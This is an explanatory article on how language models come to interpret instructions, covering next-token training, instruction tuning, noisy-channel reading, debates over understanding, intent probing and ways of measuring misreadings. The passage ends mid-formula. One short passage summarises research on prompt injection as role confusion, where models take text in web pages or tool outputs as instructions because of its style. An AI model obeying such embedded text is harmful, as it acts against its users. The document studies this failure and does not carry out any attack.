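# How prediction shapes the way language models read long, ambiguous and adversarial instructions

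## How a text predictor comes to read instructions

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents all run on such models, and people direct them in ordinary language, with anything from a one-line question to a contract with instructions at the top. A useful result depends on inferring what the writer wants done (the intent) from words that may be ambiguous, leave out something essential, run to hundreds of pages, or include a stranger's text that looks like an instruction. Models get this ability first from learning to predict text and then from several later rounds of training, each of which changes what "predicting" means.

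### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts a text into tokens, pieces roughly the length of a word. The model takes the tokens so far and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing*, the standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), uses the opening "So long and thanks for" as an example. With a vocabulary simplified to four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program draws one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

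Training uses the same probabilities. Nobody has to label anything, because the actual next token is already there on the page. At each position the penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, a quantity also known as its surprisal. If the text goes on with "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, about 0.82; if it goes on with "that", it is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. Over a stretch of T tokens the loss is the average:

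loss = (1/T) × Σ −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

Training makes small adjustments to the network's weights, over trillions of tokens, to lower this average. A surprising amount of knowledge helps with that. Jurafsky and Martin point out that arithmetic helps to finish "The square root of 4 is", and that some botany helps with "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by". Whether any of this amounts to understanding is disputed. They also note that if "he" often follows "The professor said that" in the training text, the model comes to associate professors with men. Predicting what usually comes next lowers the loss, whether the pattern reflects a fact about the world or a habit of writers.

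A language model can interpret text through next-token prediction alone. Jurafsky and Martin give a model the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. They take the more probable word as the model's classification of the sentence.

### From base model to assistant

A model with only this training is a base model, and it makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" and then the same question about Italy. This is a reasonable prediction, since quizzes and worksheets contain questions in runs. Lambert also shows Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was".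 It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. At this stage, the model's probabilities estimate how a document would continue, and an instruction is just part of the document.

Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant. Broadly, the term covers further training on example answers and on ratings of answers, though many writers, including Lambert, use it only for the first. Training on example answers uses the same loss as before, but the text now consists of instructions paired with good responses. Trainers mask the instructions so that only the response tokens count towards the loss. The model is therefore still trained to predict text, but only a competent assistant's replies and not what users will ask.

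Ratings change more than that. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A one-point lead thus corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers A. The assistant then writes complete responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Lambert stresses that this method works on the response as a whole, whereas training on examples works token by token, and that it also teaches the model which responses to avoid. He also warns that the score is only a proxy for what people want. If the raters misread a request, training on their preferences rewards answers that misread it in the same way.

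A later kind of reinforcement learning replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The model tries each problem several times, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely, often over hundreds of passes through the same problems. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, made the method famous in January 2025. Lambert reports that training after the base model used only about 5% of R1's computing, but that reinforcement learning has taken a growing share in leading models since.

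After reinforcement learning, the model is still mechanically a next-token predictor. It outputs a probability for every possible next token, one token at a time, based on the preceding text. But those probabilities no longer estimate how some existing document continues. They are closer to a policy, a set of tendencies to write in certain ways because responses written that way earned reward. The phrase "just predicts the next word" is therefore a good description of the output but not of the training. The later training stages start from the base model's weights, so what it learned about how text continues does not disappear.

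The training stages also overlap. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step in building a family of models at the Allen Institute for AI, including the training data. The base model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion more chosen to strengthen particular skills. The researchers deliberately included instructions and worked-out reasoning in this second set. A model described as a "base model" has therefore seldom been trained only on ordinary documents.

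Many current models have a thinking mode, where they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some let the user or developer switch it on and off, while the Olmo team released separate Think and Instruct models instead. When Lambert asked DeepSeek R1 for a short poem about a goldfish, the model first wrote a long passage of notes. It restated the request, went on to imagery, and settled on perhaps four stanzas to keep the poem concise. These notes are tokens like any others, and every later token depends on them. The model can therefore write down one interpretation of the request and then revise it, but an early misreading that stays in the notes can steer everything that follows.

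### One text, several speakers

A conversation reaches the model as a single string of tokens. Software wraps each message in role tags, which mark whether it comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. In Lambert's example, the developer tells the model to be a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model answers by continuing the text from there.

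The user typically sees only part of this string. The developer's message, called the system prompt, goes in silently before the user's text and can be long. Jurafsky and Martin cite one of 1,700 words for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Search results and other tool outputs go into the same string. A thinking mode's notes have their own tags, which many models place inside the assistant's turn, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes. All of this text forms the context the model has when it answers. Predicting now means continuing one speaker's part in a text with several speakers. The tags are tokens in the same stream as the messages, and the model has to learn from training how much weight to give them.

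### Reading as inference

Research on human readers offers a compact way to say what good reading requires. People slip when they speak and write, so a sensible reader treats the words as evidence about the message. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, applied this idea to whole sentences, and it goes by the name of the noisy-channel model. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, state it in terms of messages:

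P(message | words) ∝ P(words | message) × P(message)

The middle term is the probability that someone with this message in mind would have produced exactly these words, including any slips. The last term is the prior, which is how probable the message was before anyone read the words. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each candidate message's product by the sum of all the products gives its probability.

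The sentence "The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that the mother handed her daughter to a candle. The obvious alternative is that she gave the candle to the daughter and the writer dropped "to". Suppose, for illustration, that the sensible message has a prior probability of 0.99 and the literal one 0.01. Suppose also that a writer with the sensible message drops the "to" 5% of the time, and that a writer with the literal message always produces these words.

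| Message | Prior | Chance of these words | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The daughter receives the candle | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.0495 | 83% |
| The candle receives the daughter | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.0100 | 17% |

The sensible reading is more probable even though the words fit it far less well. Its probability depends on the assumed slip rate. If the writer drops a "to" only once in 200 times, the probability falls to 33% and the reader should read the sentence literally. If the writer drops it one time in five, the probability rises to 95%. People seem to adjust in the same direction. Wu and Cai cite an experiment in which listeners inferred the sensible message more often when the speaker had a strong foreign accent.

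Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, had people correct sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed", where either the verb is wrong or the writer meant "gifts". The corrections reflected both how likely each message was and how often people make each kind of error. This is good evidence that both terms in the formula matter to human readers, but weaker evidence about the mechanism. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes the source of readings like the one with the candle as still controversial. Some researchers think the misreading happens during comprehension, while others think it happens afterwards, when people answer the experimenter's question.

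The connection with text prediction lies in the prior. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, which is a fair stand-in for how likely anyone was to say it. Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025), in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, used language models for this purpose. They studied sentences like "More students have been to Russia than I have", which sound fine until one tries to say what they compare. Combining the models' probabilities with data on how people interpret such sentences, they could predict which versions people would find more acceptable. So next-token prediction supplies a rich prior almost by definition. It must teach something about slips too, since ordinary text is full of them, but the loss never asks a model to keep the two apart. Nor does anyone need to suppose that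 a model carries out this multiplication internally. The formula says what a reader should weigh, and that makes it a useful standard for sorting misreadings. (Models that misread simple requests in 2026 also solved open problems in mathematics, so misreading is not a sign of general incapacity.)

A model's prior can be so strong that the model reads a familiar message where the writer meant an unusual one. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, gave seven models sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and asked who did what. They then put addition problems between the words and had the models solve those too. With this extra task, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, shifted towards the plausible reading in four of the six sentence types. Two newer OpenAI models showed the same tendency but stayed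 close to 100% correct. The other four models did worse whenever the sums were present, whether or not they had to solve them. The bias towards plausible readings is hard to fix because the same habit that makes a model miss an odd but deliberate request also lets it correct a typing error.

Models also make the opposite error and read text too literally. *PILAPS* (2026), a test of irony, humour and implied meaning in English and Chinese, found that overly literal answers were the most common type of error in 31 of 32 combinations of model and language. On Chinese irony, they made up about 76% of the models' errors and 15% of people's. The answer options may be part of the cause, because the literal ones are very close in meaning to the test sentence, which can make them stand out when the case is ambiguous. Even so, models do not always choose the likeliest interpretation.

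Another problem arises when several readings remain plausible but the answer reflects only one. A bonnet is usually the cover of a car engine to a British speaker and a hat to an American. Wu and Cai describe listeners who used the speaker's accent to decide which was meant, but a typed request for the price of a new bonnet has no accent. If the hat is 55% likely and the engine cover 45%, it may be sensible to ask which is meant or to answer for both. A model that simply gives the price of a hat ignores the second reading, and its answer may show no sign of the doubt.

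A language model can accept a long text and still give some words less weight in its answer than they should have. The formula assumes that every relevant word enters the calculation, including a condition on page 3 that changes what a request on page 90 means. Olmo 3 can take in about 65,000 tokens after a stage of training on long documents, but that stage used at most 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the number used in the general training before it.

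Finally, a model can be mistaken about who is speaking. The same sentence is an instruction when the user writes it but only text to summarise when it appears in a web page the user wants summarised, so both terms of the formula depend on the speaker. Role tags are meant to identify the speaker, but *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model can also infer the speaker from a message's style and content, since short commands usually do come from users. In the experiments of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, style largely determined which speaker a model's internal activations represented, and the tags did not reliably separate one speaker from another.

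## Whether prediction can amount to understanding

On the noisy-channel account, reading means inferring what someone meant from their words. People disagree about whether a system that learned only to predict text can do this, and part of the disagreement is over what "understand" means. If a user pastes in a long email and adds "I can't face this before lunch", they probably want a short summary. The claim that a model understood this request could mean at least three things.

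In one sense, a model understands a request if it responds to the purpose, whatever the phrasing. It writes a summary here and would also write one for "what's the gist?" *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) treats this ability as a quantity to measure. In another sense, the model understands if it represents the purpose internally, so that some state inside the network differs between users who want a summary and users who want sympathy, and the difference holds across wordings. The most demanding sense requires the model to grasp a communicative intention as the philosopher Paul Grice defined it. For Grice, a speaker means something by an utterance when they intend it to have an effect on an audience and intend the audience to recognise that intention. A reader who grasps this intention believes that the user wants a summary and chose those words so that the reader would see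 this.

A system can have any of these without the others. A customer-service program with a large enough table matching phrasings to actions would respond correctly without any internal state representing a purpose. A spam filter separates messages meant to defraud from messages meant to inform, but nobody supposes that it regards the sender as a person with aims. A person can recognise that a colleague wants praise and still criticise them.

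### The sceptical argument

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning. Much of their argument depends on how they define their terms. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve, and it concerns something outside language, such as opening a window. Meaning is the set of pairs (e, i) in which expression e can evoke intent i, and understanding is working out i from e. Listeners do this by combining the expression's conventional meaning, which stays constant across uses, with what they know about the situation. For example, if a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", that person has to work out that the photographer wants a pose with a hand tucked inside a coat.

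Bender and Koller's thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and telegraphing each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and in time can predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only need to sound coherent. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus does not know what a coconut is, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to in similar exchanges. A may be satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks, and the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

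The argument has three premises:

1. The training data of a language model is only form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to learn that relation.

The claim about training data is the easiest to attack. Bender and Koller discuss the objection that public Java code includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs, so a model trained on code gets some information about what programs do. They accept this, but reply that the learner must already be able to recognise a unit test, and that such data is partly grounded and so no longer pure form. This concession matters more now than it did in 2020. Their argument covers systems trained only to predict strings and exempts those trained on tasks that carry information about meaning. Human ratings carry some of this information because they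 record whether a reply did what a person wanted. Many models also take in images, and coding agents get feedback on whether their programs run. The argument therefore fits base models much better than assistants, although van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that an agent's feedback still reaches it mostly as text.

Philosophers disagree about what meaning is. Piantadosi and Hill, as described in the review by van Duijn and colleagues, hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has perceived justice or a prime number, and text is a good place to learn how such concepts relate. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it because they belong to a community that uses the name, and that a model trained on the community's text may be able to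 refer to it too. A sceptic can reply that someone who has never seen Andromeda has at least seen stars. Bender and Koller object that treating meaning as relations among expressions leaves out the purpose of language, which is to convey intents. Their objection has some force for instructions. In their example of A, who is facing a bear, knowing how "rope" relates to "knot" is useful but leaves out A's intent, which is to survive.

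The claim that form carries too little information is partly empirical, and newer evidence counts against it. Li and colleagues, whose work van Duijn and colleagues describe, trained a small network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Yet they could read the state of the board off its activations, and when they edited that internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited one. Abdou and colleagues found that in models trained only on text, the relations between colour words are much like the relations people perceive between the colours. Text evidently carries information about the things that shaped it. Bender and Koller argue, however, that similarity structure is only a weak reflection of meaning, and on their view a model with a well-ordered set of colour words still could not point to anything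 red.

Their prediction about behaviour has held up less well. When they gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants give usable advice, but they have had more than form to learn from, so their success doesn't cleanly refute the prediction. Bender and Koller also argued that no amount of text would be enough, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That assumes memorising is the only alternative to understanding, but the Othello network shows that a predictor can learn something more general than a list of replies.

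*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes a newer sceptical argument, which starts from Grice. It holds that a speaker's intentions fix what an expression means on a given occasion, that language models have no such intentions, and that their outputs therefore mean nothing. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the first premise. They argue that the conventions of English give "Madrid is the capital of Spain" its meaning, whatever produced it, and that one could not accuse a chatbot of making up a quotation unless its words meant something. They add that being meaningful is an easy standard to meet, and deliberately leave open whether the chatbot itself means anything. Their argument therefore gives no reason to think that a model grasps a user's intention when it reads.

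### The argument from low loss

The opposing argument also starts from the training task. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made it in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: to predict the next token well, a model has to understand the reality that led someone to write it. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. What people write depends on what they mean, want and believe.
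2. A model that captures those things therefore predicts better and has a lower loss.
3. Training lowers the loss far enough for the model to acquire them.

Both sides accept the first premise. Bender and Koller themselves say that whatever the octopus learned reflects the intents of A and B. A sceptic can object that the record is incomplete, because people leave out of their messages what the other person can already see. The usual reply is that billions of writers leave out different things.

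*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives formal support for the second premise. Suppose a test is used to tell a model's continuations from real ones, based on passages of k tokens. It might check grammar, or whether a calculation is correct. If the test flags the model's passages more often than real ones, by a margin α, Cao and Vempala prove that a suitable change to the model would lower its average loss by at least α²/4k per token. So if a model has the lowest loss possible for its size, and making it slightly larger would barely lower that loss, no test of limited size can distinguish its passages from real ones by more than a small margin. They proved this for recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind current chatbots. The theorem would also cover a test of whether a reply fits what the sender wanted, if a small network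 could perform that test.

The guaranteed gain is small, however, though the true gain may be larger. For a margin of 10 percentage points and passages of 100 tokens, it is 0.000025 per token, compared with a loss of 0.82 for the single word "all" in Jurafsky and Martin's example. The theorem also bounds the size of the model but lets its computing time grow exponentially with the length of the passage. Cao and Vempala give the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" as a case where prediction gets too hard. The writer of such a text could have multiplied the primes, which is easy, but the model is given the product first and has to factor it. Intent poses a similar problem, since a writer starts from it and a reader has to recover it. Finally, the theorem concerns matching the training text, so if people in that text often misread each other's requests, a perfect predictor will misread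 them equally often.

The weak point is the assumption that modelling intent always improves prediction. It does so only when the text that follows depends on the intent and no simpler cue predicts that text equally well. Suppose 95% of people who post a draft online want criticism and 5% want congratulations, and the first word of the reply depends on which. A model that ignores the difference and always predicts 95 to 5 has an average loss of about 0.20 on that word. A model that recognises each poster's intent perfectly has a loss of zero. If only one word in a thousand depends on intent, recognising it lowers the average loss by just 0.0002 per token. With an even split, the loss without intent would be 0.69 and the gain more than three times as large. Modelling intent therefore improves prediction least where nearly everyone has the same intent, which is also where an unusual request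 most needs careful reading.

Good prediction can also coexist with a poor model of what lies behind the text. Vafa and colleagues, in another study that van Duijn and colleagues review, trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the predictions, it was full of impossible streets, and performance collapsed when they forced unusual but valid detours. An Othello model trained on randomly generated games passed similar tests of coherence, whereas one trained on championship games did not. Random games cover far more of what can happen on the board. People's requests to each other are more like taxi rides, with a few common routes and many rare ones. (How probable a text is also affects accuracy more directly, as the section on familiar patterns explains.)

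### A shortcut that training can teach

Training may not teach a model to look ahead, even where doing so would lower the loss. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) distinguish this problem from the more familiar criticism that errors accumulate during generation, when the model continues from its own earlier output. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. That criticism assumes the model has learned to predict each token well, in which case a program that checks its work and backtracks could correct the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan question whether the model has learned to do this. During training it always sees the correct beginning of the answer, a procedure called teacher forcing, which can make the next token easy to predict without looking ahead.

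Their demonstration is a path-finding task on a star-shaped graph, in which several arms run outwards from a central start node and never meet. The model receives all the connections in random order, together with the start and the goal, which is the end of one arm, and has to write out the path between them. In one example, the start is node 29, the goal is node 2 and the correct path is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. An easy method is to trace the path back from the goal and then write it in the opposite order. Node 2 has only one neighbour, 59, and from there the path leads back through 6 and 12 to the start.

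Training with the correct prefix undermines this. When the model has to predict 6, its input already contains 12, so it can find the connection that begins with 12 and copy the other end. It can get 59 and then 2 the same way, without ever using the goal. Only the choice of 12 requires looking ahead, because the start node has a neighbour on every arm. Once the model has learned to copy the other nodes, it has to learn the whole backward search from that one token, and a search with one wrong step is no more accurate than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the copying trick the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

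The models tested, including a pretrained GPT-2, learned 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about as often as if they had picked an arm at random, which is one time in five with five arms. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Two changes to the training confirmed the diagnosis. Even small models solved the task when the path was written backwards. Hiding the correct prefix worked on some easier graphs, but in most cases the models then could not fit even the training data.

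In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) showed that models can learn the path task through ordinary next-token training with small changes, such as masking some tokens of the correct prefix, because they then have to practise parts of the search. Frydenlund concludes that the broader claim against next-token prediction is unfounded or at least very limited, but also finds that the task gets harder as the graphs grow. Models trained on ordinary text do look ahead to some extent. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in work that van Duijn and colleagues discuss, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates candidate rhyme words before it writes the second line of a couplet, and that suppressing the chosen word changes the line. The path task is best taken as proof that training can fail to find a solution that would lower the loss.

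An ambiguous instruction poses a similar problem. Once an example answer has begun "Here is a summary", the model can predict the rest from those words and the email, so only the opening tokens train it to work out what the user wanted. This is an analogy, and ordinary training text is far more varied than star graphs, but it suggests one reason a thinking mode might help. The model can work out the user's purpose before it starts its answer.

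### "Just a next-token predictor"

Both arguments infer what a model can contain from the task that trained it, as does the common remark that a language model is just a next-token predictor. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, object that this remark explains too little. They compare a system trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that fact cannot explain why the first can name the pitchers of the 1970s but cannot say how to whisk an egg. The explanation requires knowing which relations among tokens each system has learned. Grzankowski et al. compare the remark to the view that evolution is only about genes, which biologists found too narrow because it ignored how genes work together in a genome and an organism.

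Grzankowski and colleagues also argue from function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but its makers went on to redesign it as a toy, and now it is one. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers have not reworked it for that purpose, so it remains a product for displacing water. Language models resemble Play-Doh, because instruction tuning remakes them as assistants. This works for assistants but not for base models, and it establishes what a model is for, which is a different matter from whether it understands. (They set aside the question of whether models are sensitive to meaning.)

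In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that calling an AI a next-token predictor confuses levels of description. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, and many neuroscientists believe that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input, but someone doing a sum is thinking about arithmetic, not about reproduction or predicting sensations. Similarly, he argues, next-token prediction shaped the model's internal workings without determining what they are like. His example comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that it tracks its position in the line along a spiral in a six-dimensional space and rotates the spiral to make comparisons.

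The analogy with evolution rebuts a bad argument against understanding, but it does not show that models understand. A mechanism for counting characters shows that prediction can produce elaborate machinery, but not whether any of that machinery tracks what a user wants. The notes a model writes in a thinking mode do not settle the question either. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes experiments in which Subbarao Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct notes with incorrect or irrelevant ones without making it worse at a formal reasoning task. To find out what a model represents, researchers have to examine its activations.

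### Intent that a model represents but does not use

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, did this for one kind of intent. A sender shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or a critical evaluation. Both versions of a message end in identical words, which announce the birdhouse and say it works now. They differ only in the opening, where the sender either expresses pride or asks for blunt criticism. Kwon took the model's activations just before it began its reply and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two intents apart.

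To test whether the probe was merely picking up words like "blunt", Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each intent, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. A classifier based only on which words occurred scored 48% on the unseen phrasing, no better than chance. In the smallest Qwen model, the probe scored 74% at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24, while probes trained on shuffled labels never exceeded 61%. The probe reached 100% in all six instruction-tuned models. When both versions contained an explicit request, so that the presence of a request could not distinguish them, the probe still scored 90 to 100% in the four models tested, compared with 69% for the word-based classifier.

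Two results are relevant to the argument from low loss. The probe scored 99% in the base versions of two models, so the models had learned the distinction from predicting text, before instruction tuning. When the model had to infer the sender's unstated preference, for example from whether the birdhouse was a birthday present or part of a portfolio, the probe scored 87 to 95%, against 65% for the word-based classifier.

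The replies were another matter. Kwon counted how often a model acknowledged the work of someone who wanted recognition without offering unrequested feedback.

| Model | Intent honoured by default | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Steering adds a direction, learned from the two intents, to the model's activations while it writes. In the first three models, it greatly raised the share of replies that fitted the intent. With 60 messages per model, the improvement was clear in each, but the differences among the three could be due to chance.

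A probe shows that a simple classifier can extract some information from a model. It does not show that the model uses that information, as the gap between the probe scores and the replies illustrates. It also does not show what the information is about. The word-based classifier treats "blunt" and "harsh" as unrelated, while any language model represents them as related, so the probe may detect a general contrast between pride and criticism. Kwon tried to separate intent from warmth by training a probe on warm messages and testing it on neutral ones. It scored 83% in one model and 63% in another, both above chance. Even a reliable label for "wants recognition" would fall well short of Grice's notion, in which the reader recognises that the sender means the reader to see that wish.

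Steering is better evidence that an internal direction affects behaviour, but here it was imprecise. Even when senders had asked for criticism, steering cut the share of replies offering any from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in another. When Kwon repeated the work with people who wanted either support or practical help, the probe scored 71 to 86%, but random directions changed the replies as much as the learned one did.

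The mismatch also may not always be a failure of understanding. An offer of feedback may be harmless, and an assistant whose training rewarded offers of help will tend to make them. Asking the smallest Qwen model to consider what the person was looking for lowered its score from 65% to 45%, while stating the intent explicitly raised it to 93%. Kwon compared base and instruction-tuned versions only with the probe, so the study cannot show whether instruction tuning caused the mismatch. All six models were small and open, with at most 14 billion parameters, because the method needs access to activations, which the companies behind the strongest models do not provide. A larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model honoured the wish for recognition 78% of the time.

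## How misreadings are measured

A right answer does not show that a model understood the question. When a user asks "What's the capital of France?", a model may reply "Paris" because it worked out what the user wanted, or because those words came just before "Paris" in many training documents, and the reply looks the same in both cases. A model may also read a question correctly and still answer wrongly because it lacks the fact. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its designers intend it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this term from psychological testing to language models. One way to address the problem is to vary the request in controlled ways and see which changes alter the answer.

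### Separating intent from phrasing

In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Nadav Kunievsky and James Evans define understanding by two conditions. Consistency requires that prompts with the same intent produce the same distribution of answers. Sensitivity requires that prompts with different intents produce different distributions. A model must meet both, because a program can meet one without understanding anything, as when it answers "42" to everything (consistent) or repeats the prompt back (sensitive). An evaluator first converts each answer into a value, usually a number, so that "three" and "3" count as the same answer, and then applies the conditions to those values.

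To see how far a model meets the conditions, Kunievsky and Evans put each prompt to it many times and split the variance of the answers into three parts:

- **Intent:** how much the average answer varies from one intent to another.
- **Phrasing:** how much the average answer varies between wordings of the same intent.
- **Residual uncertainty:** how much repeated answers to the same prompt vary.

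Dividing each part by the total variance gives shares that add up to 1. Suppose a model gives each of two loan applicants a score out of ten, and the bank words its request in two ways. The intent is to assess one particular applicant.

| Applicant | Wording | Mean score | Variance of repeated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Applicant A averages 7 and applicant B averages 3. Each is 2 away from the overall mean of 5, so the variance due to intent is 2², or 4. A's two wordings are each 1 away from 7, which gives a variance of 1, while B's wordings all average 3, which gives a variance of 0. The variance due to phrasing is the average of the two, or 0.5. The residual variance is 1, so the total is 5.5, and the shares are about 73% intent, 9% phrasing and 18% residual.

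Kunievsky and Evans also combine two of these quantities into an index. They first calculate intent's share of the variance that the prompt explains, here 4 out of 4.5, or 89%. The index is the harmonic mean of this share and the overall intent share of 73%, which comes to 0.80. A harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a model that gives much the same scatter of answers to every question scores low, even though it hardly reacts to phrasing.

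The experiment used questions with a range of plausible answers, such as how much vitamin C one medium-sized orange contains. There were 24 questions in each of five domains: transport, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Replacing "orange" with words such as "kiwi" or "tomato" gave 12 intents per question. To vary the phrasing, GPT-4.1 translated each question through two other languages and back into English. At least one of the two was Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, which differ greatly from English in structure and vocabulary. GPT-4.1 then discarded versions that had changed the meaning or the speaker, and an algorithm picked the ten most varied of 500 candidates. The five models each answered every prompt 25 times, producing 1,772,492 usable answers in total.

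Intent explained about 20% of the variance in the two smallest models, Llama 3B and 8B, and about 50% in Gemma 12B, Gemma 27B and Llama 70B. The larger models also reacted more to phrasing. When asked how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events, Gemma 27B gave answers around 40 for some wordings and often above 100 for others. Phrasing accounted for 69% of the variance on that question. Llama 3B failed in a different way on a question about bicycles crossing a bridge. Its guesses for the morning and the weekend were almost indistinguishable, and 93% of the variance was residual.

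These results cover a narrow kind of intent. Detecting that a prompt says "kiwi" where the previous one said "orange" is much easier than inferring an unstated wish, such as the wish for recognition in Kwon's study. The shares are also more useful for comparing models than as absolute quantities, since the average phrasing share is about 16% in one of the paper's robustness checks and 27% in another. The method also extends to answers that fall into categories, such as approving or rejecting a loan. For these, Kunievsky and Evans replace variance with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the category is, and calculate the same three shares.

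### Reading a preference from probabilities

Many misreadings depend on a single detail, and matched pairs, which differ only in that detail, measure these more precisely. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, used pairs that differ only in emphasis. If the question is "Who did Phil give a book to?", then "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. The words are identical, so a model that reliably prefers the good answer must be responding to how the emphasis fits the question.

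A researcher with access to a model's probabilities can compare the surprisal of the two sentences. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why the sentences have to match. As in the noisy-channel model, a sentence's probability depends partly on how likely its message is, so a likely message can make up for a grammatical mistake. GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a lower surprisal than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. In tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly unless the researchers compared matched sentences, so a low surprisal on its own mostly shows that a text resembles what people usually write.

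Surprisal can also indicate which of two readings a model prefers. "Every child climbed a tree" may mean that they all climbed the same tree or that each climbed some tree. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) puts the sentence after a context that favours one reading or the other, and takes lower surprisal as a sign that the model prefers that reading. In a garden-path sentence, surprisal rises at the word that rules out the first reading, but the rise does not show how probable each reading was beforehand. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) estimates these probabilities using models that, unlike ordinary chatbots, build explicit sentence structures. After every word, it adds up the probabilities of all the structures that fit each reading.

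If the question has two possible answers, log-odds are more direct. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave models short stories in which, for example, John puts a book in a box and someone else moves it to a basket. The story ends "John thinks the book is in the", and the log-odds are

log-odds = ln p(box) − ln p(basket)

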